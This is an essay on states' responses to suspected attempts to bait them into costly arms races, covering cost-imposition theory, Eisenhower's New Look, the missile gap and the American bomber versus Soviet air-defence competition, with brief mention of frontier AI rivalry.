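# Refusing to race: how states respond when they suspect a rival wants them to overspend on technology, from the Cold War to AI

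## What it means to be baited into an arms race

In an arms race, two or more states each spend more on their forces because the others do. According to Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the political scientist Michael Wallace reserved the term in 1979 for military budgets that grow abnormally fast on both sides because of their rivalry. By this he meant growth of more than 10 percent a year in real terms, sometimes as much as 20 or 25 percent, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. A state that merely modernises its forces does not meet this definition, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

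Both sides may come out of an arms race poorer and no safer. Most accounts, including formal models, attribute this to mutual fear. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the mechanism as the security dilemma. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, so they arm in turn. But governments have sometimes suspected that a rival wants them to waste their money.

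When a rival announces a costly new technology, such as a missile shield or a very large artificial intelligence programme, it may be a threat, and failing to answer it could be disastrous. It may also be a bluff, which the rival cannot build or does not mean to finish. Or it may be a lure, announced partly in the hope that others will exhaust themselves trying to keep up. A government usually has to choose how to respond before it can know which of these it faces, and it may face more than one, since a weapon that works can still be a lure. Soviet leaders faced this problem in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, nicknamed Star Wars), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Chinese and American officials now face a version of it over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

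### Cost imposition, and when it becomes bait

Baiting a rival into an arms race is a form of what defence planners call cost imposition, which means acting so that a rival's response costs it more than your action cost you. Kenneth Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, first came across the phrase as a Pentagon analyst comparing two fighter programmes. One was plainly better value, but a colleague argued for the other because it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman didn't understand the argument and couldn't answer it, so he gave way.

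In *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, Ekman (2014) defines cost imposition as peacetime choices about weapons, the placing of forces and ways of fighting that lead an adversary into greater hardship, "fiscal or otherwise", than the initiator bears. He calls the gap a "hardship differential". He puts cost imposition at the far end of a spectrum that begins with acquiescence, where a state leaves a rival's strength uncontested and saves its money. Between the two, a state first accepts competition, then competes efficiently, then adopts a competitive strategy. At each step along the spectrum, the state gets more military advantage for each unit of cost or hardship it suffers. Ekman thinks most military rivalries sit in the middle and that cost imposition is rare.

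A competitive strategy is a long-term peacetime plan that uses a state's lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses. The analyst Andrew Marshall outlined one against the Soviet Union in 1972, and the Pentagon adopted the approach under that name in the 1980s. Cost imposition was only one of its six goals; others included steering Soviet resources towards less threatening forces. Frank Carlucci, then secretary of defense, wrote in his annual report for fiscal year 1990 that the objective was "not to bankrupt the Soviet Union or undermine its economy", as Ekman notes. This is weak evidence about private aims, since a secretary of defense would be unlikely to announce those goals publicly even if they existed, but it does show that a competitive strategy need not involve a trap.

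Baiting is deliberate cost imposition, an attempt to draw a rival into spending that will harm it. Intent is hard to establish because ordinary competition can be ruinously expensive without anyone planning it. After Britain's battleship HMS *Dreadnought* appeared in 1906, rival navies halted the ships they were building, and Germany had to redesign the Kiel Canal to fit the larger type. Some historians credit Britain with a cost-imposing victory, but Ekman is doubtful. The Royal Navy retired 150 of its own ships in the same reforms, the new ships cost up to 30 percent more than the previous class, and one assessment he cites found that Britain and Germany put equivalent resources into naval modernisation. He complains that histories of cost imposition mostly collect successes, and that it is often unclear whether anyone intended those successes or only noticed them afterwards.

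A government that suspects bait may have good reason. The US Army sponsored a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on ways to "extend" Russia. *Extending Russia* (Dobbins, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) examined measures intended mainly to lead Russia to compete where the United States had the advantage, rather than to defend or deter. Russia would then overextend itself militarily or economically, or its regime would lose prestige. Overextension here means taking on commitments that a state's economy cannot sustain. The military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported that RAND wanted burdens on Russia that were "ideally heavier" than those on the United States, though RAND did not recommend an arms race on the Cold War scale.

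The US Air Force is asking similar questions about China. *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems*, an Air University call for research by officers, seeks "investments that could impose relative hardship or dilemmas upon the PRC". It also asks how far the service's Cold War investments imposed costs on China, which suggests that the Air Force does not regard even the old cases as settled. A RAND study and a call for officers' theses are not government policy, but a Chinese or Russian analyst who reads them will find the idea stated openly.

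Bait works only if the rival spends money on a technology, whereas denial, such as a ban on selling it advanced chips, works if the rival goes without. One policy can have both effects, as when a ban pushes the rival into building its own industry at great expense. But a state that works hard to keep a technology from a rival does not appear to be trying to lure the rival into pursuing it.

The terms for these strategies have more than one meaning. Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, uses "denial" more broadly to mean convincing a rival's leaders that they cannot reach their political aims by military means. His cost-imposing strategies include deterrence by expense as well as channelling a rival into wasteful activity, the subject of this section. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020) point out that in nuclear and conventional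 strategy, "cost imposition" commonly means threatening or inflicting costs in order to coerce. A retaliatory strike imposes costs in that sense without luring the rival into anything.

### Who is hurt more?

The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the responder must spend for each unit the initiator spends. In *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions*, Batt, Blatchford and colleagues (2024) estimate what an adversary would have to pay to restore its original effectiveness in a planned campaign, then divide that by the cost of the action that reduced its effectiveness. They count any ratio above 1 as viable cost imposition.

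Take a programme that costs 10 and draws a response costing 30, a ratio of 3. If the initiator's economy produces 1,000 a year and the responder's 500, the initiator gives up 1 percent of a year's output and the responder 6 percent. Now let the responder's economy produce 4,000. The ratio is still 3, but the responder gives up only 0.75 percent, less than the initiator. In general, the responder bears the heavier burden as a share of output only if

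response cost ÷ programme cost > responder's economy ÷ initiator's economy.

A state half its rival's size therefore comes off worse even at a ratio of 1, while a state four times its rival's size comes off worse only when the ratio exceeds 4. *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (Ekman, 2015) likewise argues that the United States can sustain a cost disadvantage indefinitely against countries with small economies.

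Shares of output are also hard to compare, partly because it is unclear which spending to count. In 2012 the United States spent $646 billion on defence, or 4.2 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), and China spent about $180 billion, or roughly 2 percent. But Ekman cites an estimate that only $226 billion of the American total, 1.5 percent of GDP, paid for forces that might be used in a conflict with China.

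The ratio should also exclude what the responder would have spent anyway. If 20 of the 30 would have gone to the same purpose without the programme, the programme imposed a cost of 10 and the true ratio is 1. In the standard Cold War example, it is uncertain how much the Soviet Union would have spent anyway on its enormous air defences against American bombers.

The economist Thomas Schelling had a more basic objection. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), he argued that there is no reason why equal percentages of national product should represent equal losses. The loss that matters to the initiator is whatever the rival gives up elsewhere in the contest. If the rival's consumers absorb the whole expense, its army may be no weaker. The expense can also fall on the army. According to a study that Ekman cites, Germany spent money on a battle fleet before 1914 that might have paid for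 two more army corps. The fleet had little effect on the First World War, while the extra troops might have made a difference in the trenches.

In Schelling's best illustration, a state buys 100 missiles at $1 each and expects 50 to survive an attack. Its rival then invents a device that would leave only 25. To keep 50 survivors, the state could double its force for a total of $200, but it instead chooses 50 invulnerable missiles at $2.20 each, for $110. The device has cost the state only $10, but it has also halved the number of missiles the state could fire in a surprise attack, which the rival may value far more. If a flimsy missile is also available at 53 cents, and a quarter of them would survive, the state does better to buy 200 of those for $106, and the rival faces twice as many missiles as before. At 57 cents, the flimsy force would cost $114, and the state would choose the invulnerable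 one again. A difference of four cents per missile therefore decides whether the device helps or endangers the rival. Schelling concluded that when the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed, which is almost always the case, the cost inflicted on an enemy is no reliable guide to one's own gain and may even accompany a loss.

Spending that a rival wants can still be worthwhile for the target, which ought to worry anyone who sets bait and complicates the target's decision. Someone once asked Schelling whether he would pay $100 for a nylon vest to stop a five-cent bullet, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. He replied that of course he would, if he treasured his life. The shooter could fairly claim to have imposed a cost, but the vest was still worth buying.

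### Ways to answer, and what counts as refusal

A government facing a rival's costly programme can match it, answer it asymmetrically, ignore it or negotiate. Most combine these responses. Matching means building something similar, and Ekman distinguishes three degrees of it: competing to win, for parity, or only to reduce one's disadvantage.

An asymmetric response blunts the rival's programme by different and cheaper means. A state that cannot afford a large fighter fleet, for example, can buy surface-to-air missiles. Ekman expects that countering a programme will usually cost less than copying it, so a state trying to bait a rival has to worry about this response. Some counters are expensive, however. By the end of 2012 China had more than 1,100 short-range ballistic missiles opposite Taiwan, and one American battery to shoot them down cost about $800 million. Ekman judged full protection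 unaffordable and recommended supplementing the batteries by hardening airfields, building spare runways and dispersing aircraft. He thought the United States might be the target of cost imposition in that contest.

Ignoring the programme is cheapest at first but leaves the state exposed if the threat is real. It can also make the bait fail because, according to Ekman, baiting works only if the rival sees itself as competing in that field; otherwise the initiator pays for its programme and gets nothing back. Similarly, for Schelling, the initiator wants the price of defence against its new threat to be "low enough to be attractive, high enough to be costly", because an opponent that finds defence hopelessly expensive will not attempt it.

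The remaining option is to negotiate, but that may not fully solve the problem. Ekman argues that a treaty capping two states' military budgets could make cost imposition more effective, because a state that has to fix one weakness must then take the money from another part of its forces.

A state refuses to race when it deliberately chooses not to match a rival's programme, even though it could do so at least in part. It may instead respond asymmetrically, ignore the programme or negotiate. Three other situations look much the same from outside.

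The state may be unable to match its rival. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, on whom Ekman draws, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on both its cost and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it, and even a rich state can fail to reorganise. Alternatively, the state's experts may think the technology will not work, so they see nothing to match, whatever the rival intends. This disbelief is easy to confuse with suspicion of bait because one can lead to the other. Officials who are sure that a missile shield is impossible may conclude that its real purpose must be to make them spend. Or the state may be racing in secret while it publicly urges restraint. Most outside accounts miss classified programmes, and a state's public modesty becomes weaker evidence of real restraint the longer it serves the state's interests.

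### Testing a claim of suspicion

It is easy to claim in hindsight that a government saw a trap and avoided it. Four questions help to check such a claim, whether it concerns the United States in the 1950s or China today.

1. Did officials voice the suspicion privately, before the decision? Public accusations are cheap. A government can denounce a rival's programme as a plot to exhaust it without believing a word of this, and retired officials may remember more foresight than they had. Minutes, memoranda and diaries from the time count for more.

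2. Did anyone act on it? The suspicion should lead to something definite, such as a smaller budget or the choice of a cheap countermeasure over a copy. Plenty of leaders have worried about being drawn into ruinous spending and then approved the spending.

3. What else explains the behaviour? The treasury may have been empty, the engineers sceptical, or a new leader more interested in housing than in missiles. If the government would have done the same against a rival with no thought of baiting it, the suspicion explains nothing.

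4. What did spending do afterwards? Total military spending and spending on the disputed technology need separate answers. A state can decline to copy one weapon and pour even more into others, which is a refusal to match but hardly restraint.

The first question is much easier to answer in some cases than in others. Most American records from the 1950s are open, and many Soviet ones became available after 1991, but records of the Chinese leadership's deliberations remain closed. The lack of a private memorandum from Beijing is therefore weak evidence that nobody there held the suspicion, and the argument about China has to rely more on budgets and programmes, which outsiders can see only partly.

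## The United States in the 1950s: Eisenhower's fear of being made to spend too much

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, in the third year of the Korean War, when defence took up about 14 percent of American output. In his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security* (1953) on 19 May, he explained his plans to cut defence spending. He said Soviet leaders had an economic target as well as a military one, and had "coldly calculated" their military threat in the hope of forcing on America and its allies "an unbearable security burden leading to economic disaster".

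This was an accusation of baiting from the president of the much richer country, and others were already making it. In April, *U.S. Considers Effects Of Defence Spending Cuts* (1953), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, had carried an American commentator's view that the Russians had spent seven years trying to "scare us into isolation and inflation".

Eisenhower had described Western rearmament differently five weeks before the radio address. In a speech on 16 April, which Professor Buzzkill's *Ike “Every Gun That is Made…Signifies…a Theft from Those Who Hunger”* (2023) quotes, he also said that Soviet power had compelled free nations to spend unprecedented sums on arms. But he called this result "ironic" for the Soviet Union, which now faced terrible new weapons. By May, he was presenting rearmament as a Soviet plan rather than a Soviet blunder. It could have been partly both, but the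 change suggests that he was not firmly committed to the theory of a plan.

### The argument inside the government

Eisenhower settled defence policy in the National Security Council, a committee of senior officials whose papers the State Department has published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Most of these papers concern the cost of defence, regardless of whether Moscow wanted America to bear it. On 30 April 1953, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Eisenhower told congressional leaders of a "dual threat" from communism abroad and a weakened economy at home. In June the council's secretary, James Lay, circulated a policy statement, *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (1953), which traced the second threat to "the cost of opposing the Soviet threat over a sustained period". Such spending could weaken the economy even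 if Moscow did not intend it to.

The suspicion that the Soviets meant to damage the American economy came up on 7 October, when the National Security Council debated a draft of its new basic policy, NSC 162. Some officials wanted to define the threat as Soviet hostility and military power, and to meet the necessary costs of security first. The Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget wanted to list the danger to the economy alongside the Soviet threat. Joseph Dodge, the budget director, argued that everyone in the room knew Soviet strategy aimed to destroy the American economy "by means of economic warfare". He thought this effort was very successful, though less dangerous than the hydrogen bomb. Eisenhower agreed that it was unrealistic to ignore the economic threat. The minutes do not show him repeating Dodge's claim about Soviet aims, and "economic warfare" could cover much more than arms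 spending.

Some of Eisenhower's senior officials made strong arguments for spending more. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, called it doctrinaire to insist on a completely balanced budget, and complained that nobody had yet worked out what an adequate defense would cost. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, said that Americans had never lived better and could afford more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had written that the country must defeat the Soviet threat even if doing so changed its way of life. Eisenhower retorted that America could "lick the whole world" if it adopted Hitler's system. Voters would accept heavy sacrifices for two or three years, he said, but no eloquence would persuade them to make sacrifices without end, and the government would then have to impose controls.

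Eisenhower ended the dispute by proposing a formula that both sides could accept: the United States had to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening its own economy. That wording opens NSC 162/2, the final policy, which he approved on 30 October. NSC 162/2 lists the primary threats as Soviet hostility, Soviet military power and communist subversion, but the list does not include Dodge's claim that Moscow was trying to wreck the economy. Its economic passages cover inflation, deficits and taxes high enough to discourage work and investment. NSC 162/2 concedes that nobody could name the level of spending at which serious damage would begin.

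### How the New Look worked

The resulting defence policy, which officials called the New Look, began with a limit on money. Eisenhower denied in his radio address that he had fitted defence to a fixed sum, and NSC 162/2 still required the government to meet the necessary costs of security. But when the National Security Council met on 29 October to adopt the policy, Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the navy, recalled that the new Joint Chiefs had received orders to find savings before they formally took office. Each annual budget then acted as a ceiling, so one service could usually grow only at another's expense.

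Nuclear weapons made the spending limit tolerable. Eisenhower told his radio audience that three aircraft with modern weapons could be nearly as destructive as the 2,700 planes that supported the breakout from Normandy in 1944. Almost 60 cents of every defence dollar would go to air power and air defence. Under NSC 162/2, the United States would treat nuclear weapons as no less available in a war than any other munitions. The army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to about 870,000 in 1960.

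Dulles gave the public explanation in January 1954, in a speech that made the phrase "massive retaliation" famous. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) argued that if an enemy could choose the time, place and method of war, America had to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, with old weapons and new ones. He thought it would do better to rely on striking back "by means and at places of our choosing", which would give "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost". According to Air Force Magazine's introduction to the speech, Eisenhower entered office convinced that Moscow meant to bankrupt America by fanning local wars. A government that believed this would want an asymmetric response, such as massive retaliation, instead of answering each local war on its own terms.

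The policy also meant accepting inferiority in some forces, especially on land. Eisenhower told the council on 29 October that he did not want to "build up equally all types and varieties of military strength". Carney warned against relying too heavily on one type. Eisenhower overruled the Joint Chiefs and would not let the minutes record their dissent, though he invited them to come back if the policy proved harmful. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, later objected that the free world had the larger population and could meet the communists in any kind of war. Wilson dismissed this as "not very important", Time reported. By March 1955 Eisenhower was ready to play down even the nuclear lead, telling reporters that after a while it might not matter much which side was ahead, according to Past Daily's *Eisenhower Holds a Press Conference March 2 1955*.

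The spending figures below come from the federal government's historical budget tables. They are rounded and cover fiscal years, which then ended on 30 June.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending ($ billion) | Share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 53 | 14 |
| 1954 | 49 | 13 |
| 1955 | 43 | 11 |
| 1956 | 43 | 10 |
| 1957 | 45 | 10 |
| 1958 | 47 | 10 |
| 1959 | 49 | 10 |
| 1960 | 48 | 9 |
| 1961 | 50 | 9 |

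The Korean armistice of July 1953 explains much of the early drop in defense spending. After 1956 spending rose slowly again in dollars, but its share of GDP slipped because the economy was growing. The budgets were still enormous for peacetime. Eisenhower's restraint is visible mainly in comparison with what others wanted. NSC 141, a plan left behind by Truman's officials, had called for roughly $20 billion more.

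### Sputnik and the gaps

The first of two alarms that tested the policy came in 1955, when American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and politicians began to speak of a bomber gap. Eisenhower agreed to build B-52 bombers faster, and in 1956 Congress gave the air force about $900 million more than he had requested.

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could do this could also carry a warhead to America, and the shock was great enough that commentators in 2025 called the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment". A month after the launch, a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower a secret study known as the Gaither Report, after the panel's first chairman, Rowan Gaither. The panel warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers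 on the ground. It wanted to raise the planned force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and build fallout shelters across the country. The panel thought the economy could afford the programme, which would cost about $44 billion over five years and add nearly a fifth to annual defence spending.

Eisenhower refused the shelter programme and most of the extra missiles, but he made some concessions. In January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion in additional defence money for the current year, and he sped up missile programmes and put more bombers on alert. He also created the space agency NASA and signed a law that paid for science education. The press obtained the panel's findings, and Democrats attacked him over a missile gap. Time's *The Presidency Crossfire* reported that early in 1960 they wanted to raise the 1961 defence budget from $41 billion, on a narrower count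 than the table's, to $42 billion or even $44 billion, an increase of about 7 percent at most.

Neither the bomber gap nor the missile gap existed. In 1957, American intelligence had forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1961. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, it put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25. The Soviet heavy bomber force never reached 200 in those years. In *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the historian Kyle Balzer blames analysts who assumed that the Soviet Union shared America's aims and could build whatever America could. Some put its production at 500 missiles a year, but it was spending more on air defence than on long-range attack.

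### Why Eisenhower held back

Eisenhower's decisions in 1953 cannot have rested on private knowledge that the bomber and missile gaps were false, because the U-2 spy plane did not fly over the Soviet Union until July 1956. The flights do help explain his later calm about bombers. He had less evidence about missiles. The U-2 photographed only part of the country, and official estimates in 1959 and 1960 still allowed for a Soviet force of hundreds. His refusal to race was partly a bet, and he could not defend it properly in public without revealing the flights.

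Fiscal conservatism explains much more. Eisenhower's party wanted lower taxes and a balanced budget, and its leaders in Congress thought him too generous to the military. When he told them in April 1953 that he would cut $8.4 billion from Truman's budget, Senator Robert Taft replied that he could hardly express his disappointment, and predicted that the programme would lose Republicans the next election. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, largely agreed with Taft. Such men would have demanded cuts even if the Soviet Union had not been trying to make the United States overspend.

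The fear of being baited into overspending therefore looks like a supporting argument for the New Look. Officials voiced it in secret before the decision, so it was more than a slogan. It may also have influenced the policy's reliance on nuclear weapons, since a wish to save money alone could have produced smaller forces of every kind. But nuclear weapons were also the cheapest way to threaten a large country, which offers another explanation for that reliance.

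The fear was also politically useful. Eisenhower had to persuade Americans to spend less without convincing them that the danger had passed. *Candor And Korea* describes his administration's worry that talk of peace would make the public unwilling to bear high military spending at all. In a *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles* later in his presidency, he feared that people might tire of "these huge expenditures" and refuse even the necessary ones. If Moscow wanted America to overspend, then spending less was a way to resist Moscow, and a president could ask the public to economize while still asking it to sustain the Cold War effort.

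Eisenhower refused to match the Soviet army or to race against forecasts of Soviet missiles, but he raced far ahead in nuclear warheads. The American nuclear stockpile grew from little more than 1,000 weapons in 1953 to over 18,000 in 1960. Truthout's *How One Paragraph in a Single Speech Has Skewed the Eisenhower Record* argues, harshly but fairly, that he kept approving "weapons of overkill" although he understood the economic risks.

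### Was there a Soviet plan?

Eisenhower and Dulles offered only thin evidence in public that the Soviets wanted the United States to overspend. Eisenhower said the Soviets had "plainly said" that free people could not keep both their way of life and an enormous military, but he cited no speech or document. Dulles cited Lenin, who he said had planned to overextend the free nations in efforts "beyond their strength, so that they come to practical bankruptcy", after which "our victory is assured".

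The words match a passage about revolution in Lenin's *“Left-Wing” Communism*, written in 1920, but Dulles had joined two separate conditions. Lenin thought the time for revolution would come when the classes hostile to the communists had worn themselves out in a struggle "beyond their strength", and when the wavering middle-class democrats had disgraced themselves through their "practical bankruptcy", meaning that people would see they were useless. The passage has nothing to do with military budgets. Americans quoted Lenin loosely in these years. American Heritage's *What Did Lenin Say* could not trace another favourite quotation, that the way to destroy capitalism was to debauch its currency, to his works.

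The economics are also evidence against a Soviet plan to make America overspend. NSC 162/2 put Soviet military spending at about one-sixth of national output, a heavier burden than America's even at its Korean War peak. The Gaither panel thought the Soviet economy was a little over a third the size of the American one. On those figures, Moscow would have had to provoke nearly three dollars of American spending for each dollar's worth of its own to make the two burdens equal. *We Need a True Balance of Defense*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that Americans matched the Soviet effort while enjoying the highest living standards in history, whereas Soviet citizens had to live a "Spartan" existence to sustain it.

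None of this rules out that some in Moscow hoped the Americans would ruin themselves. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev certainly bluffed. To frighten the West and win concessions, he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. If the boasts were also meant to lure America into overspending, they worked poorly. They helped push America into spending more, but the missiles it bought left the Soviet Union further behind.

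### Kennedy drops the ceiling

John Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap and took office in January 1961. Within weeks his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no gap. Kennedy went ahead with the build-up anyway. In March he told Congress that arbitrary budget ceilings should not limit the armed forces, and he accelerated the Polaris submarine missile and the land-based Minuteman. During the Berlin crisis that summer he asked for another $3.2 billion. He also enlarged the army so that it could fight the limited wars that Eisenhower had tried to avoid preparing for. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines.

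Defence spending rose from $50 billion in 1961 to about $55 billion in 1964, but its share of GDP continued to fall because the economy grew faster. Eisenhower had probably underestimated what the country could afford. His ceiling on spending had also depended heavily on the authority he had gained by commanding the Allied armies in Europe, which let him tell the Joint Chiefs that they were asking for too much. Kennedy did not have that authority and, in 1961, had little wish to limit their requests.

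## American bombers and Soviet air defence: cost imposition as a policy

Eisenhower feared that Moscow was trying to make America overspend, and by the early 1970s some American strategists hoped to do the same to Moscow. Their favourite example was the bomber. The United States kept a large bomber force long after it had missiles that could reach the same targets, and later added the B-1 and the radar-evading B-2. The Soviet Union spent heavily on radars, interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles to stop American bombers. There is surprisingly little evidence that anyone planned this, or that it hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States, though writers on cost imposition often present it as their best case.

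### Andrew Marshall's long competition

The idea owes most to Andrew Marshall, who had worked at RAND since 1949. In April 1972 RAND issued his classified report for the Air Force, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. The government declassified it in March 2010, according to the cover of a German translation, RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972).

Marshall worried about American waste as well as Soviet strength. CIA analysts believed that Moscow had increased its military budget without increasing the share of its spending that went to defence, so it could probably sustain the increases. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), a biography of Marshall, describes his fear that the United States would price itself out of the competition. It was spending great sums to guard against very unlikely events and doing little to make life harder for the Soviets.

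Pentagon analysts usually asked which weapon could destroy a given set of targets most cheaply. Marshall wanted them to treat each new aircraft as one move in a contest that might last decades, between two sides with limited money. He believed the United States should steer that contest into fields where it was strong. His thinking drew on work at Harvard Business School about how large organisations compete.

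James Schlesinger, an economist who had worked with Marshall at RAND, became secretary of defense in 1973. That October he put Marshall in charge of the new Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon staff that compares American and foreign forces over long periods. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) quotes Marshall's recollection that Schlesinger had come to RAND aiming to outlast the Soviets and to encourage them to spend on things that threatened America less.

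### How the method worked

The method begins with studying the rival's habits. In 1967 a Pentagon official asked Marshall how to forecast Soviet reactions to changes in American forces, and Marshall replied with propositions mostly about bureaucracy. He argued that the separate parts of the Soviet military strongly influenced which weapons the country bought, each pursuing its own interests, and that secrecy made this influence even stronger than in the West. Each part fought to keep its share of the budget and usually succeeded, and budgeting routines also shaped the forces. On this view, the Soviet Union might keep buying a weapon long after it stopped making strategic sense.

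Andrew May, an associate director of Marshall's office, gave similar advice in an interview for Manea's *The Art of Tailoring Competitive Strategies* (2014). He recommended looking for spending by the rival that seems to make no sense, finding out what drives it and, if the cause looks durable, amplifying it. He thought this was more efficient than trying to create a new fear. He recalled that some people at first resisted using such strategies against the Soviet Union because they assumed a centralised government would notice its mistakes and correct them at once.

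Next, the planner chooses a programme that draws on one of their own side's lasting strengths and triggers the rival's habit. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a review for the Pentagon, explains that the rival's response should suit its own values and interests, because otherwise nobody could predict it. The planner then forecasts that response and prepares a further move. Pentagon guidance called for planning at least three steps (move, response and counter-response) and looking fifteen to twenty years or more ahead. A good move might lead the rival to keep forces that were easy to defeat, or to replace equipment that the move had made obsolete.

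Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, tried to make this way of thinking routine. In February 1986 he announced what became the Competitive Strategies Initiative, and the next year he set up a council of senior officials and officers to run it. The council's first task force studied a conventional war in Europe and favoured new sensors and accurate missiles that could hit Soviet tanks and command posts far behind the front.

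These proposals could have cost the West a great deal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* (1989) cited Pentagon estimates of $20 billion to $25 billion a year above planned budgets. The think tank supported the Initiative, but it warned that Soviet forces might defeat some of the new weapons with smoke, decoys or jamming. In the mid-1980s the Soviets had already fitted tanks with armour that explodes outwards against an incoming missile, which made almost all of NATO's hand-held anti-tank weapons obsolete.

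Marshall's propositions about the Soviet military bureaucracy also applied fairly well to the Pentagon, where the armed services feared for their budgets. When Weinberger's office asked for examples of competitive strategies, one service replied that its current spending plan was one. In November 1988 the deputy secretary of defense signed a memorandum that, according to Andre, effectively derailed the Initiative. Insiders believed that the services and the Joint Staff were behind the memorandum.

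### Why bombers seemed a good move

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and soon bombed Moscow, which left Soviet leaders with a lasting fear of air attack. After the war they made air defence a separate armed service with high standing in the military. According to Balzer, they also spent 1 to 2 percent of GDP on underground command centres. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, called the Soviet effort "the greatest single military error in the world".

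Defending against bombers was expensive for the Soviet Union because it had about 12,000 miles of border to protect, and a bomber crew could choose where to cross it. Whenever the Americans found a new way in, the Soviets had to improve their defences along much of that border. In the 1950s they built missiles that could hit high-flying aircraft, so American crews began training to fly low, where radar has trouble seeing them. The Soviets then deployed low-altitude defences in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Americans responded with cruise missiles and the B-1, which could both fly fast and close to the ground, and then with stealth aircraft.

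Schlesinger argued for the B-1 in a memorandum to President Gerald Ford in December 1974. He wrote that the bomber would complicate Soviet planning and "force large air defense expenditures" that might otherwise go to "more worrisome Soviet programs". He was claiming both that the Soviet Union would spend more and that the money would come out of programs more dangerous to the United States. The second effect could be valuable even if the bombers cost more than the defences.

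### What each side spent

The usual figure for Soviet spending comes from Weinberger, who in January 1987 put the cost of surface-to-air missiles alone at $120 billion. He was asking Congress for money at the time, so he had an interest in a high figure. The sum leaves out early-warning radars, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of them built only to intercept bombers.

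Histories of the case often omit the cost of the bombers. Ekman estimated that the United States paid about $128 billion, in 1987 dollars, to buy its main bombers from the B-47 to the B-2 and the tankers that refuelled them. This excludes later upgrades, crews, bases and fuel. He called the American effort a "qualified success", pending better accounts. He cited a 2012 book, edited by Mahnken, which noted that nobody had made a detailed case study of the interaction between American bombers and Soviet air defence.

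These two figures give a cost-exchange ratio of 0.94, so the Soviet Union spent slightly less than the United States, but its economy was much smaller. The table assumes that Soviet output was half of America's, which is close to the CIA's estimate at the time. It shows how the result changes with the share of the $120 billion that Moscow spent only because of American bombers.

| Share of the spending that the bombers caused | Cost-exchange ratio | Soviet burden as a share of output, relative to the American burden |
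|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 1.9 times |
| Three-quarters | 0.70 | 1.4 times |
| Half | 0.47 | 0.9 times |
| One-quarter | 0.23 | 0.5 times |

The bombers therefore burdened the Soviet Union more than the United States only if they caused more than about 53 percent of Soviet missile spending. Including the cost of interceptors and radars would lower that threshold, while including the cost of operating the bombers would raise it.

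The American figure needs the same correction. The Air Force wanted bombers anyway, because crews could disperse them in a crisis, recall them after take-off and use them in conventional wars. If the United States would have bought every bomber for these reasons, any extra Soviet spending cost it nothing more, and the ratio can't show whether the policy paid off. But cost imposition would then have been a welcome side effect that had no influence on what the United States bought.

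### A reason for the bombers, or a later justification?

Most of the bomber force was built too early for cost imposition to explain it. Boeing delivered the last B-52 in 1962, ten years before Marshall's report. American leaders had bought the B-47 and B-52 to deliver nuclear weapons at a time when they had few other ways to do so.

Officials made this argument before the later purchases, so it was more than a story invented after the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 1966 McNamara cited the costs to the Soviet Union as part of his case for acquiring bombers, as Ekman notes. Schlesinger's memorandum to Ford is better evidence, since he wrote it privately and before the government had decided whether to produce the B-1. According to Andre, Weinberger's planning guidance for 1981 and 1982 also stressed imposing costs on the Soviets.

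Still, the idea of imposing costs on the Soviets seems to have had little effect on American decisions about bombers. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and relied on cruise missiles, which older bombers could carry. Ronald Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, as part of a general build-up that gave the Air Force much of what it had long wanted. The Initiative came too late to influence either choice. Weinberger used the bombers as a historical example when he presented his new approach to Congress.

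Marshall acknowledged that, in the past cases he knew of, officials had applied the idea with little staff work or detailed analysis. The benefits had seemed "almost self-evident" to them, and perhaps someone had made a rough estimate of the cost-exchange ratio. The Pentagon later wrote down a more thorough method, in which planners study a rival's habits and then work through its likely responses.

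Mahnken says the Defense Department pursued competitive strategies "first unconsciously and later consciously". He told Manea, in *Lessons From Previous Competitive Strategies* (2014), that the United States understood Soviet decision-making imperfectly, but well enough to exploit Soviet tendencies. This is a reasonable account of how a large government learns, and it implies that for part of the Cold War the United States imposed costs without baiting anyone, because baiting requires intent.

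### Would Moscow have spent the money anyway?

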